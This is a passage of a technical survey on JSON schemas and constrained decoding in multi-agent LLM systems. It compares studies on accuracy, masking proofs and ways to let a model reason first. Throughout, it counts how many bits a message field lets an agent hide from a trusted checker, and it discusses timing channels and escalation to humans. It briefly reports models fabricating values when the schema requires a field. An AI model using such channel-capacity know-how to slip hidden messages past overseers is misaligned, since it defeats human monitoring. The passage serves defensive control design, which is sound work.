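| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced by a mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

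Asking for JSON helped two of the models and cost the third 3.4 points. The mask cost all three something, from 1.2 points for Qwen to 25.3 for Llama. (Verma describes the gpt-oss figure as noisy.)

Nguyen and colleagues found that the mask left accuracy unchanged or raised it. They tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics and on a task that involves giving the last letters of several names. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and only turned the mask on or off.

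In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used only instructions, without a mask, and still measured the largest losses. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, and GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. The score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, barely changed. Fan concludes that a format lowers a model's performance only when the model is near the limit of its capacity.

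The table gives each change in percentage points, with a minus sign for a loss:

| Study | Models | Effect of the request | Further effect of the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | six open | −3.9 on average | −1.6 on average |
| Verma | three open | −3.4 to +5.7 | −25.3 to −1.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ten open | mostly negative | zero or positive |
| Fan | four closed | −36.2 to −0.6 | not tested |

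### What could explain the conflict

Much of the difference probably comes from scoring. If a model writes the right answer in a broken format, Lee and colleagues count it as right and Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B for JSON, it scored 0% on GSM8K without the mask and 86.7% with it. The model's mathematical ability was the same in both cases, but without the mask only 0.2% of its answers parsed as the requested JSON. Under these rules, even a perfect JSON object fails if the model wraps it in code-block markers.

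This is a reasonable way to score a system whose receiver rejects invalid messages, but the gains are then weak evidence about reasoning. A better test uses a model that writes valid JSON even without the mask. Qwen3-8B did so every time on a version of the letter task with eight names, and it scored 34.4% both with and without the mask.

Verma shows that scoring rules alone can change results substantially. Three rules for extracting the final number from the same set of GSM8K answers gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%.

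The studies may also differ in how much the model could reason before answering. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a model asked for JSON sometimes writes out its working first and adds the JSON at the end. A mask that starts at the first token prevents this, so if the schema has no field for the working, the model has to answer immediately. That could explain a loss as large as Llama's in Verma's test. Nguyen and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field, and an earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.8% on GSM8K under the mask, only six points below its best result with free reasoning.

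Two of the studies tested Haiku 4.5. It showed no loss in the study by Lee and colleagues, which used small schemas with a field for the reasoning and one for the answer. It lost 36 points with Fan's main schema, which took 1,774 characters to describe and included the known values, the approach and a check of every step, among other things. When Fan cut the schema down to an answer and a single reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better than in free text.

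The token limit explains most of the rest. Haiku ran out of space in 49% of its JSON answers when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its score up to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free text. But GPT-4o mini never ran out of space, and a higher limit hardly helped it, so truncation can't be the only cause. Fan also gave the models an equally detailed prompt that asked for prose. GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with it, so about 19 of the 28 points it lost came from the format and the rest from the longer instructions.

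Fan's claim that Sonnet is immune is weaker than it looks. When he later repeated the test with the large schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. He attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, since the other conditions stayed stable, but he can't check that from outside.

A problem similar to Haiku's nearly led Verma to report a false result. In his first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, far below its usual 92% or so. The model's thinking mode was still on, and its long chains of reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. He noticed only because the score was implausibly low. A smaller error of this kind could easily be mistaken for an effect of the format.

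For most models, the mask itself seems to harm reasoning only a little if the schema leaves room to reason. The exceptions are large enough that designers should test the model, schema and engine they intend to use, and raise the token limit until almost no answers are cut off. Most of the tested models are small, and results may differ for newer and larger ones.

### A proof that masking does no harm

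Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning r and now writes its answer, and let y be the correct answer, made up of n tokens. Let z₁ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step of the correct answer, z₂ the total at the second, and so on. Masking divides by each of these totals in turn. If p is a probability without the mask and q is the same probability with it, then

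q(y | r) = p(y | r) / (z₁ · z₂ · … · zₙ)

None of the totals can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't make the result smaller. The mask therefore never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the grammar permits. It raises that probability whenever it removes a token that the model might have written at some step in that answer.

This is why masking raised "done" from 0.30 to 0.625 in the earlier status example.

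The proof is correct, but it rests on assumptions that often fail:

- *The grammar permits the correct answer.* A schema that offers only "done" and "failed" gives an agent no way to report that a task is half finished. Engines can also block values that the schema allows, as XGrammar did with −12 in dottxt's test.
- *Only one wording counts as correct.* The proof treats "finished" as a wrong answer, so it ignores the fall in the total probability of reporting success, from 82% to 62.5%, in the same example.
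- *The reasoning stays the same.* If the model reasons inside the JSON, the mask can change the reasoning as well as the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in a small experiment. They told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but set the mask to allow only other words, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

The third assumption matters most for reasoning tasks. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it works carefully and 40% of the time when it takes a shortcut. Without a format, it works carefully in 80% of cases, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Now suppose the format reduces careful work to 30% of cases, while the mask raises both success rates by five percentage points, as the proof allows. Overall accuracy then falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%.

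Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraining reasoning can help or hurt. In their tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of 2026 competition problems by 6.6%.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* and use it to explain why masking does harm. Under the equation, masking also makes any wrong answer that the grammar permits more likely, and the increase is largest where the model gave the required tokens the least probability. In the earlier example, the mask raised "done" from 0.30 to 0.50, consistent with the proof, but it also raised "blocked" from 0.03 to 0.50.

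The mask helped in that example if an invalid message counts as a failure. If the checker instead lets the sender try again, "done" would have come out 91% of the time without the mask, so the mask did harm. But retries give the sender another signal to use, so a defender may still prefer the mask and look for other ways to protect accuracy.

### What a model can't work out in a short answer

Banerjee and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't depend on how masking redistributes probability. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of consecutive computation steps for each token. When it reasons in text, it can write down an intermediate result and build on it, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. A grammar that permits only a finite set of answers limits that length, and therefore the number of steps.

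Their result says that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. (The proof also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.)

Suppose an agent must report a task as "blocked" if any chain of dependencies leads from it to an unfinished task. This requires checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another, a problem that complexity theorists widely believe lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can always choose the right status immediately, whatever the length of the task list. A suitably built model can follow the chain one link at a time if it is allowed to reason freely first. Banerjee and colleagues base this on earlier work showing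 that, for any computer program, there is such a model that can run it using one token per step.

The limit concerns inputs that can grow without bound, so it doesn't mean a model will fail on a list of ten tasks. It covers any format with a finite number of messages, including the task report with its 40-character note. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for grammars with infinitely many messages. The limit disappears if the model reasons before the grammar applies.

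Allowing reasoning before the answer can provably restore the power lost to a strict grammar, without loosening the format of the answer. A designer replaces the grammar G with a larger one in which every output consists of reasoning R followed by an answer from G. The model can then take as many steps as it needs before giving an answer that still fits G.

### Ways to let the model reason first

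The simplest remedy is to add a reasoning field to the schema. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field and 58.7%, slightly above its free-text score, when the schema also had a reasoning field. The other three models lost at most about five points without the reasoning field.

The reasoning field must come before the answer, because text written afterwards can't influence an answer the model has already given. Rules for field order can put the answer first without warning. An engine that sorts fields alphabetically puts "answer" before "reason". Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. A designer should therefore make the reasoning field required and check the order in real output. A trusted checker can safely sort the fields later.

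Some methods keep the reasoning outside the JSON and turn the mask on only for the answer. CRANE, which Banerjee and colleagues built on their proof, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, then applies the mask until the closing marker. In their tests on word problems whose answers are formulas, one 8-billion-parameter model got 13% right with the mask on throughout, 21% with free reasoning and no mask, and 31% with CRANE. Gains for other models were often smaller, such as 3 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

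InWriting works similarly but switches when the model would otherwise end its text. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Both methods need control of the sampler, so a customer can't add them to a closed model that doesn't expose its token probabilities.

Splitting the task into two calls works with any model. The first answers the question in free text, and the second converts that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Built-in thinking, where the model writes a hidden chain of reasoning before its visible answer, improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Fan got a similar result by telling the model to think first and format afterwards in a single reply, which recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what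 GPT-4o mini had lost.

It is not obvious why hidden reasoning helps, since the request for JSON is still in the prompt. Lee and colleagues point to length as an explanation. Models usually wrote more in free text than in a structured format, and the answers whose length changed most were the most likely to go from right to wrong. But the hidden reasoning stayed about as long with a format as without one.

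### Draft-conditioned decoding

Reddy and colleagues explain the benefit of a draft through the totals in the proof. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of z at some step, the mask changes the model's distribution by

log2(1/z) bits

in the standard measure of distance between distributions. A model that wants to start with "The answer is" may give an opening bracket a probability of only 1%, so forcing the bracket costs log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. These costs add up over the message. If the model has its own finished answer in front of it and only needs to copy it into JSON, the bracket might have a probability of 90%, which costs about 0.15 bits.

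Draft-conditioned constrained decoding therefore has a model write a draft without format constraints, then generates the message from both the question and the draft. The mask applies only to the message. Since the second step is mostly copying, a smaller model can often do it.

In one example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a single answer field. Plain constrained decoding gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When the model wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters. The average over six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

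Some of this improvement may come from the chance to reason, rather than from the mask interfering less with the model's output. In the equation example, the schema has no field for working, so the draft is also the model's first chance to solve the problem step by step. Adding a reasoning field to the schema might therefore achieve some of the same gain with one call.

### Tighter fields can also help

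Some restrictions can add security without reducing accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a mask that only enforces the shape of the JSON from one that also rules out impossible values. In the letter task with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when the mask enforced only the JSON shape and 71.0% when it also enforced the four-letter rule.

One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its working but then wrote "oya". When the schema required a fourth letter, it wrote "oyaa". Part of the gain came because the schema gave the model information about the answer. Still, restricting a field to a range of numbers or a list of allowed values may improve accuracy and reduce what an agent can hide in the field, as long as the schema allows every correct answer.

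### When a schema suppresses tool calls

An agent may need to read a file or run a test before it can report. If the mask for the task report is active from the first token, the agent can write only an opening bracket and then the report's first field. It can't write the tokens that begin a tool call, so it has to fill in the status from what it already knows, and it produces a valid report on a test it never ran.

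Developers can prevent this by turning on the report's schema only for the final message, or by using a grammar that accepts either a tool call or a report. The grammar for tool calls should also allow the model to make no call. When Verma gave models requests that none of the available tools suited, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases and Mistral 7B in only 46.0%, and a mask that requires a call would reduce both figures to zero.

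Fan tested a related case in which the model submits its answer through a tool. When he forced GPT-4o mini to call the tool, it wrote only the tool's arguments, with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When he let it choose whether to call the tool, it did so in 8 of 100 attempts but got 57% right. GPT-4o usually wrote its reasoning and called the tool in the same reply, and also scored 57%.

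A valid call can still be wrong. In Verma's test of single function calls, a mask raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were valid from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and the mask did not change how many were correct.

### Keep the reasoning out of the message

The accuracy studies generally treat the reasoning as part of the output, regardless of who reads it. Who reads it matters to a defender, because a reasoning field of up to 1,000 printable characters can carry about 6,570 bits, more than 400 times as much as a task report with no note and a confidence in tenths. If the field reaches the other agent, restricting the remaining fields does almost nothing to limit what the message can hide.

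The free text therefore has to stay on the sender's side of the trusted checker:

| Method | Where the reasoning is | What the checker has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning field | inside the JSON | delete the field before forwarding |
| CRANE or InWriting | before the JSON, in the same output | forward only the JSON |
| Two calls, or a draft | in a separate text | forward only the second output |
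| Built-in thinking | in a hidden trace | confirm that the service doesn't pass the trace on |

In a system with two calls, the receiving agent must not do the formatting, because it would then read the draft. The model that formats the message should have no other contact with the receiver. The checker can save the reasoning for human overseers in a log the receiver can't read.

If the checker removes the reasoning, its length doesn't change the number of permitted messages. A choice among 24 reports still carries at most 4.58 bits. But longer reasoning delays the report, so a checker that releases messages on a schedule to close the timing channel has to leave honest agents enough time to finish reasoning.

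## What can agents no longer tell each other under a strict schema?

If a checker deletes the reasoning before forwarding a report, the receiver never learns why the sender chose its values. Suppose the task report also has no note, and gives confidence only in tenths. The table shows some things an agent might want to tell the next one, and the closest it can get:

| Kind of message | What the agent would write in prose | Closest valid values |
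| --- | --- | --- |
| Unforeseen case | "The login page works, but my fix deleted the users' saved addresses." | done, high priority |
| Condition | "Done, as long as nobody upgrades the database before Friday." | done |
| Reason for doubt | "Probably done, but I couldn't test it on a phone." | done, 0.6 |
| Question | "Did you mean the staff login or the customer login?" | blocked |
| Fault in the schema | "Payments now belong to agent_9, but the list stops at agent_8." | agent_8 |

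The checker accepts all of these values, but none of them gives the receiver the information it most needs. A designer can add some of this information to the schema in advance. For example, if database upgrades often cause trouble, an enumerated field can include "until the next upgrade" as a condition, but the designer can't add an option for an accident that nobody has thought of.

### Doubts and questions

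The receiver can't tell from a confidence of 0.6 what to do about the doubt. It should rerun the tests if their results were mixed, or try the page on a phone if nobody has. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls a related loss structural flattening, in which a handoff preserves the number but not its link to what it qualifies. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible next step, in which the sender commits to a single answer while still unsure because the format requires one, and later agents treat that answer as settled.

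Confidence numbers without reasons are also hard to combine. Suppose two agents each report 80% confidence that the page works, and the receiver started with even odds. If the agents ran independent tests, the receiver can multiply their odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both read the same test log, the combined confidence is still 80%. The 4-bit `evidence_id` field can show when the evidence is shared, because two reports that cite E11 rely on the same record.

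A confidence field may even do harm. In *LDP*, which describes a protocol for delegating work between agents, Prakash (2026) had a model combine the opinions of three others on 15 tasks. A judge model gave the results an average of 7.85 out of 10 without confidence scores and 7.65 with accurate ones. The average fell to 6.85 when one opinion carried an inflated score of 0.99 and a false mark of verification, though individual scores varied so much that this drop could be chance. Still, if receivers gain nothing from a confidence field, a designer can delete it and remove the 3.46 bits it can carry.

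Under a strict schema, an agent can ask a question only if there is a message type for it. An example schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has eight types, including "query", "reject" and "failure". The choice of type carries at most 3 bits, but the agent writes the question itself in a free-text field. A stricter version could let the agent name one of five parts of its instructions and mark it as missing or contradictory. That allows ten possible questions, or about 3.3 bits, but the agent couldn't ask whether an instruction refers to the staff login or the customer login.

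Agents don't always need to ask each other questions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that a single compact message can work as well as a query and a reply. The sender then has to include the right facts without being asked, so the schema needs fields for them.

### How "unknown" becomes a false answer

An agent that doesn't know the state of a task still has to pick one of the four status values.

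In *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models extract data from images, a model that can't find the answer for a required enumerated field with no default must give the first value on the list. In the task report, that would turn an unknown status into "done" and an unknown priority into "low". The rule makes sense for keeping benchmark outputs valid, but in a working system it would hide every task whose state nobody knows. Like a tie-break rule, it leaves the sender no choice, but the value it requires here is false.

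Without such a rule, models invent a value. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models about things their input didn't mention, in three formats: prose, JSON with an explicit option not to answer, and JSON with required fields and no such option. In the last format, nine open models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all fabricated answers 100% of the time. These rates reflect the schema as much as the models, because the format allowed no honest answer. When fields were required, even a prompt instruction meant to prevent invented answers had no effect on four of the six models tested.

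*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes fields that hold a value, fields that are explicitly `null`, and fields that are absent. A model makes an omission when it leaves out a value that the document contains, and an invention when it supplies one that the document doesn't contain. A schema that requires every field and forbids `null` prevents omissions but encourages inventions. Inventions are worse for the receiver, which can detect a missing field but not a made-up value.

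Adding "unknown" to each list gives the five fields 5, 4, 12, 9 and 17 values and raises the report's capacity only slightly, from 14.04 to 15.16 bits. A sender can claim not to know something it does know, but the 15.16 bits already include that choice.

Agents may not use the value when they should, just as Mistral 7B often called a tool in Verma's test when none suited. A designer who tests for this should also check whether the list is the cause. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) does this by giving a model the same prompt under three conditions: up to 256 tokens to answer freely, one free line, and one line restricted to a list. If the model declines less often in both short conditions than in the long one, the cause is probably the lack of room to answer, not the list.

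### Valid output with the wrong meaning

An "unknown" value helps only if the agent realises that it doesn't know. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested how far a mask helps models that misunderstand the task. He gave 14 tasks to five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, without a mask and then with each of two masking engines, Outlines and XGrammar. The share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models without a mask, and was 100% for every model with either engine.

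The mask also removed some content errors. Without it, two of the models reading a receipt wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask made them write numbers, which were correct. Llama 3.2 1B's average content score across all tasks rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar.

The mask did not prevent other errors. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B made only the search, with or without a mask, and the schema allowed this because its `minItems` keyword required only one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because Chavan's score for tool calls checks that each required argument is present, but not what it contains.

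The schema could have required both calls, which would have caught the missing email but not the empty one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the general problem "wrong answer, valid schema" and considers it most serious in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Chavan's numbers are rough because each model did each task only once per condition, so a single task accounts for seven percentage points of validity. Larger models will make fewer such mistakes, but a receiver that gets only valid messages can't use formatting errors as a sign of one.

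### "Other" and its alternatives

Designers usually handle unforeseen cases by adding an "other" option with a text field. The agent can then report the deleted addresses, but it can also hide information in the text. A field with 12 listed reasons can carry 3.6 bits. Adding "other" with 40 printable characters of text raises that to 262.8 bits. Honest agents might need "other" only once in fifty reports, so their logs would look almost as orderly as before, but an agent hiding information could use it every time.

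LDP similarly lets agents abandon the schema for a whole message. If a structured message fails validation, the agents fall back to simpler formats and finally to plain text, which every agent must accept. In a simulation, all tasks finished with this fallback and 35% without it, although Prakash cautions that these figures follow from the protocol's rules, not from real failures. The fallback is dangerous for a defender because a sender can break the schema on purpose and then send unlimited text. A trusted checker should hold back an invalid message instead.

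The alternatives cost far less capacity:

| Rule for the field | Capacity per report |
| --- | --- |
| 12 listed reasons | 3.6 bits |
| with "unknown" added | 3.7 bits |
| with "unknown" and "escalated" added, and text that only a person sees | 3.8 bits |
| 20 reasons, after a review | 4.3 bits |
| 12 reasons, and "other" with text at most once in 50 reports | 8.9 bits on average |
| 12 reasons, and "other" with text at any time | 262.8 bits |

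Escalation suits the cases that matter most, including faults in the schema itself. The agent writes to a person in full sentences, while the other agent sees only the word "escalated". *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) includes such an option, "Talk to a Human", in one of its closed lists for models. The person's reply to the other agent also needs limits. A choice of "proceed", "stop", "retry" or "reassign" carries at most 2 bits, but if the person can paste in the first agent's explanation, the free text gets through. Escalation also takes people's time. If 2% of 1,000 daily reports are escalated and each takes five minutes, the total is 100 minutes a day.

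A rate limit on text lets agents explain rare problems to each other directly. The average of 8.9 bits includes the choice of which report contains the text. This average can mislead, because a single permitted text is long enough to contain an encryption key.

Reviewing the schema regularly reduces the need for the other exits. People read the escalated cases and add values for those that keep coming up. Going from 12 reasons to 20 adds only 0.7 bits to what the field can carry. The reviewers should word the new values themselves. The first agent to meet a new problem still has to escalate it. All these estimates of what is lost come from counting, and how well agents work under such rules still needs testing.

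### Shorter messages in agent teams

Several studies have compared message formats in teams of agents. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, first tested five common ways of passing on an agent's output, using Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one setting, two agents each saw half of ten Wikipedia passages and answered questions that required facts from two of them. In the other, four agents worked in sequence as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

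No method was best in every setting. Passing on only the conclusion worked fairly well when agents worked in sequence, because each agent could tell from the previous agent's role how to use it. It worked much worse when the evidence was split between agents, because an agent also needed to know what its partner had seen and what was still missing.

The PACT protocol reduces each message to three fields, which give the action taken or needed, the state or evidence behind it, and the result. Agents can still reason at length in private. Compared with three earlier methods, PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens on average and usually did at least as well on the tasks. On HotpotQA, one of two question sets with split evidence, an 8-billion-parameter model using all three fields scored 69.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. The score fell to 64.9 without the action field and 65.2 without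 the state field. With only the result field, it fell to 64.3 and the agents used 12.9% more tokens.

Huang and colleagues also used PACT to trim what two open coding agents carry from one turn to the next. With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 of 500 problems instead of 97. SWE-agent solved 121 instead of 128 but read only half as many tokens. Chance could explain both changes in the number solved.

All three of PACT's fields hold text that the sender chooses, so its gains don't show that agents can do without free text. PACT does suggest that a stricter schema has to keep a field for the requested action and one for the evidence, since agents did poorly when messages contained only a result.

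### Free, semi-structured and structured protocols

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared three formats directly. Agents wrote freely, filled labelled slots with natural language, or filled a fixed JSON object. The team used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, with its thinking mode off, on HotpotQA and a set of programming problems. Two automatic methods, adapted from the prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPRO, then rewrote the agents' instructions. The table gives average scores in percent over four ways of organising the team:

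| Format | Original instructions | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Semi-structured | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Structured | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original instructions, structured teams scored up to 3.2 points lower than free-text teams. After optimisation, they nearly matched free text in one case and beat it in the other. Bai and Shi think a shared structure makes improvements to one agent easier to pass on to the rest. The structured teams also started lower, so they had more room to improve. About two-thirds of their final lead over free text comes from a single combination, in which HotpotQA accuracy rose from 28% to 48%.

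Comparing formats with the same instructions can therefore be unfair to the stricter ones. But this test, too, provides little evidence about closed schemas. The structured format is described as taking its values from a finite set, yet the published example contains a full-sentence summary, a list of reasoning steps, and facts copied from Wikipedia.

### Typed fields and prose inside JSON

Prakash compared plain text with two kinds of JSON, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 20 tasks for each format. One kind, typed frames, has separate fields for the task type, instruction and expected output. These frames averaged 765 tokens, against 1,215 for plain text. The other kind put the same prose inside a JSON wrapper and saved only 7%, because the wording stayed as long.

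The judge model gave similar quality scores to typed frames (5.70 out of 10) and text (5.54). But there were so few tasks, and the scores varied so much, that a true difference of two points in either direction would fit the data. The instruction field also holds free text, so typed frames are no better than PACT at limiting what an agent can hide.

### Tool choices in plain language

Somma and colleagues found the largest differences between models. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a model chooses tools either through the usual structured call or by writing YES or NO next to each tool's name on a list. Across 14 models and 8,560 attempts, the models chose correctly 62.3% of the time with the list and 47.4% with the structured call. The list raised accuracy by 43.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, made almost no difference for GPT-5, and, on incomplete data, lowered accuracy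 by 33.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many of the failures were technical. Two models produced 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls, and one of those models, Mistral 7B, has no built-in support for such calls. The tools took no arguments, each attempt was a single turn, and the agents did not send each other messages.

Both formats can express the same choices, so the results are about how a model writes down its choice. One list had seven tools, and seven yes-or-no answers can carry 7 bits. A structured call that can name any subset of the seven can carry the same amount, once a checker has sorted the names and removed duplicates. A model that does badly with structured calls can therefore write the yes-or-no list, with its thinking beside it, and a trusted checker can turn the answers into canonical JSON, so the designer can keep the strict format between the agents.

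### Fewer tokens, same secrets

These studies measure tokens and task success, not how much agents can hide in their messages. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) replaced JSON with a more compact notation and saved up to 27% of tokens while sending the same data, but the choice of values can hide exactly as much in either notation. Shortening free text does reduce its hidden capacity, but not by enough to matter much. A 400-character text shortened by 37% can still carry about 1,650 bits.

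### Which exchanges suit a strict schema

Free text also loses information, especially when several agents pass it along. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent had to tell the next that work must stop. When the restriction arrived directly as a recorded state, none of 120 handoffs lost it, according to a separate model that audited them. When a rewording put a deadline first, or left the approval for a later agent to settle, 28.3% of handoffs lost the restriction. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had chains of agents rewrite a complete handoff at every step. Rigid formats had drawbacks, but JSON with fixed field names drifted so little that the ranking of the formats changed along the chain. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs because a program can check whether anything is missing.

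Strict schemas therefore suit exchanges where the receiver has a known set of responses and the same facts matter every time, such as routing a task, approving a request, choosing a tool or passing on a restriction. The shopping and calendar agents that Jacob and colleagues tested fit this description, and they lost no accuracy when typed values replaced free text.

Strict schemas work poorly for diagnosis and joint investigation because the agents don't know in advance which facts will matter. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent did much worse with a typed handoff. Agents that each hold part of the evidence face a similar problem unless the schema has room for that evidence. For such work, a designer can give the whole job to one agent, so that no free text has to pass between agents, or accept a high-capacity channel and restrict what the receiving agent is allowed to do.

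Most of this evidence comes from small models and from formats that still contain text. A direct test would give the same team a series of schemas, ranging from 24 permitted reports to free text, and record the bits and task success for each. It should include tasks that the schema's author didn't plan for, because testing only expected cases would make a closed list look better than it is.
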